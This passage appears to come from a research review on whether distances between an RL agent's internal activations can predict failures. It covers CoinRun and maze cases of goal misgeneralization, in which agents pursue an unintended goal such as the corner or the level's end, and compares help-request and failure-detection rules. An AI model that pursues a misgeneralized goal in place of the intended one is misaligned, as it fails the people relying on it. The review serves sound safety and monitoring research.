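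Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, come closest to measuring this. They trained one CoinRun agent with the coin at the end of each level and an expert agent with randomly placed coins. In 1,000 test levels, the first agent could ask the expert for an action. One rule for when to ask used Deep SVDD, which trains an extra network to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. The inputs were either the game pictures or the activations in the agent's last hidden layer.

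The distance-based rule worked better on activations than on images, and the activation version also did better than rules based on the agent's uncertainty about its action. But it only matched requesting help at random moments. Trinh and colleagues found no relationship between the requests it triggered and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level. Under the uncertainty-based rules, the agent mostly requested help at the final wall, after it had already missed the coin.

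Two more rules were trained directly on the test levels, using reward, to find out how much a better rule could achieve. The rule that received pictures requested help in 11.4% of the steps with a coin in view and in none of the steps without one. The rule that received the agent's activations requested help in 6.1% of the steps with a coin in view and 13.4% of those without. This second rule seemed to respond to ledges, where coins often were and where the expert's jumps were useful.

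Trinh and colleagues conclude that the activations don't represent the coin at all. That would be conflation, but the evidence is not quite strong enough to show it, because ledges may have been easier for the trained rule to use. A probe trained to predict the coin's position from the activations would be a more direct test. Both trained rules also did far better than random requests, so the activations evidently contained useful information about when the agent needed help, even though a distance computed from them did not reveal it. Deep SVDD may be partly responsible, because its extra network can also discard information.

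Conflation probably doesn't explain the failures of the maze agent that Mini and colleagues examined. Langosco and colleagues had trained this agent with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Its network clearly represents the cheese's position, since 11 channels track it and editing them redirects the agent. The agent can therefore fail even though the middle of the network represents the change. A distance measured there might be large whether the agent goes to the cheese or ignores it.

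A large distance would not identify the agent's goal either, as a third environment shows. Agents learned to collect keys and open chests in levels with twice as many chests as keys, and were rewarded only for opening chests. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The distance may well be large from the first frame of a test level, but it would be equally large for an agent that had learned to value only the chests. Distance could indicate that the conditions had changed, but an observer would have to watch the agent's behaviour to find out which goal it was pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by also scoring agents on the suspected wrong goal, for example by counting the keys they carry.

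### Unfamiliar states that cause no trouble

The clearest cases of distant but successful behaviour come from robot experiments by Römer and colleagues, where a simple distance alarm flagged 76% of the successful attempts. Training with noise along principal components, described earlier, is also meant to make large shifts harmless. There seems to be no experiment in which a reinforcement learning agent showed both a large distance from the reference set and an unchanged return in the same test condition.

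Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence. For each pair of states in their maze game, they compared the difference in estimated value, v, with the distance between representations, d, each divided by its largest value in that network. From these they computed a diversity score:

diversity = 1 − average over pairs of min[v/(d + 0.01), 1]

If two states differ by 0.1 in value, the fraction is 0.91 when their distance is 0.1 and 0.12 when it is 0.8, and the lower fraction means higher diversity. A diverse network therefore places many states with similar values far apart. The networks that transferred best to new goals had medium to high diversity, so this seems to be common in useful representations.

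This evidence is limited because the values are the network's own estimates and the distances are between pairs of states. Two states in opposite corners of a maze can be far apart even when both are in the reference set, so a large distance between them doesn't mean that either is unfamiliar.

A natural change that an agent handles well would be a good test of whether a large distance can be harmless. The PPO agent that played Amidar slightly better than usual against pigs is a good candidate, because a large distance there would be a false alarm. Adding a large shift in the 508 directions that can't affect the action would also produce harmless distance, but this would be less informative because the return would be unchanged by design.

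### Predictors that use other information

Predicting failure from distance leads to both kinds of error, so another measure may work better. The simplest alternative is the agent's confidence in its action, which can be measured by the gap between the two Q-values. In the opening example, this gap is 0.2 in the training state, 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B. Treating smaller gaps as riskier would rank B above A, which is correct if the concern is changed behaviour.

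In Danesh and colleagues' benchmark for handing control to an expert, such confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues also trained hand-over rules directly on the test tasks, as Trinh and colleagues had done. In 15 environments, rules given the raw observation did better than rules given only the agent's activations or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to perform a task doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract. Another possible reason is that the observation contains details the network has discarded, such as a misplaced coin. Neither approach is reliable, since requesting help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

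Simple facts about the environment can also predict failure. Mini and colleagues predicted whether the maze agent would reach the cheese from the cheese's distance to the top right corner, its distance in steps to the junction where the two routes split, and its straight-line distance to that junction. The predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, against 71.4% for always predicting success. An activation distance should have to beat 82.4% on the same mazes before anyone calls it a good predictor. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the more ambitious approach of predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 environments, and reports that its predictive model fits the data well.

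A third type of predictor is the agent's training experience. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared two agents in noisy versions of simplified Atari games, one trained in the noisy game and the other in the original game without noise. The agent trained without noise often earned more reward. An agent can therefore do better in unfamiliar conditions than one that trained in them.

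To explain when this happens, Bono and colleagues computed the divergence between the two agents, which is the percentage of all state-action combinations that only one of them had tried. If both agents tried 70% of the combinations, the first alone tried 10% and the second alone tried 20%, the divergence is 30%. The rank correlation between divergence and the difference in reward was 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong. Squaring these figures shows that divergence accounts for about 18% of the variation in ranks in PacMan and 7% in Pong.

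The sign of the correlation conflicts with the comparison of groups. Bono and colleagues define the difference as the reward of the agent without noisy training minus that of the other agent, so a positive correlation would mean that the agent without noisy training does relatively better when the two have explored differently. But average divergence was higher in the games where that agent did worse. Bono and colleagues may have reversed the subtraction when they computed the correlation.

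A more basic reason not to rank these figures against those for activation distance is that the main agents stored their values in tables, so they had no activations to compare. The divergence also describes whole games rather than single states, and it can't give advance warning because computing it requires a second agent already trained in the test conditions. A fair comparison would compute both measures for the same deep agents. To give advance warning, the measure would have to replace the second agent, perhaps with a count of how often the first agent had tried its chosen action in similar states. This count might detect the failures involving untried actions that distance misses.

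### Properties of whole representations

Other researchers have related the geometry of a representation to how fast an agent learns or how well it adapts. These results are about choosing between representations and are little help in identifying the states where a given agent is likely to fail.

McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some agents received camera images, and others short codes from an autoencoder pretrained on such images. When the object was always in the same place, the agents with codes succeeded nearly every time after 10,000 episodes, while those with images succeeded about 20% of the time. When the object was placed randomly, the success rate was nearly 40% with codes and close to zero with images.

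McInroe and colleagues plotted the activations using PCA and coloured each state by its reward. In agents that received codes, states with similar rewards lay close together even before training, with random weights. They conclude that a well-organised representation is a prerequisite for learning good actions. The evidence is visual, with three runs per setting, and the two types of agent had different kinds of network. The reward also depends mostly on how close the gripper is to the object, so any smooth encoding of the scene would place states with similar rewards somewhat close together.

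One of their failed agents, which received images, is an extreme case of conflation. When the object's position was random, the agent's network came to give every state the same representation. The agent never learned the task and failed in nearly every state, although the distance between any two states was zero.

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 173 goal positions for each of the 150 frozen representations. They computed five properties besides diversity, including sparsity (the share of activations that are zero) and dynamics awareness (whether consecutive states are closer together than random ones). Transfer was not best at the maximum of any property. The representations that transferred best had medium sparsity, medium to high dynamics awareness, and a high score for what they call complexity reduction.

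Complexity reduction is closely related to the sensitivity in the opening example. For each pair of states, Wang and colleagues divide the difference in estimated value by the distance between representations, then average over all pairs. A low average means high complexity reduction, so in the representations that transferred well, moving a given distance changed the estimated value relatively little on average. However, the measure depends on the arbitrary scale of the activations. Wang and colleagues divide each network's average by the largest average among all their networks, but this doesn't correct for differences in scale between networks.

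Many representations built from the usual kind of unit helped agents learn goals similar to the original one but did worse than learning from scratch on less similar goals. Representations built from a different type of unit, with sparser activations, transferred well to both. As in the Amidar transfer test, a representation that helped with one new task did not necessarily help with another.

The paired agents of Ostrovski and colleagues allow a rough test of whether networks with similar representations also behave alike. In one version, the passive agent shared the first few of its five layers with the active agent and trained only the rest. The more layers they shared, the better the passive agent played. It played as well as the active agent when they shared every layer except the output layer, which made their last hidden representations identical.

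This fits the idea that similar representations lead to similar behaviour, but sharing layers also leaves the passive agent with fewer weights to learn. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train all the layers, penalise differences between the two agents' representations by varying amounts, and check whether the gap in score shrinks as the representations become more alike.
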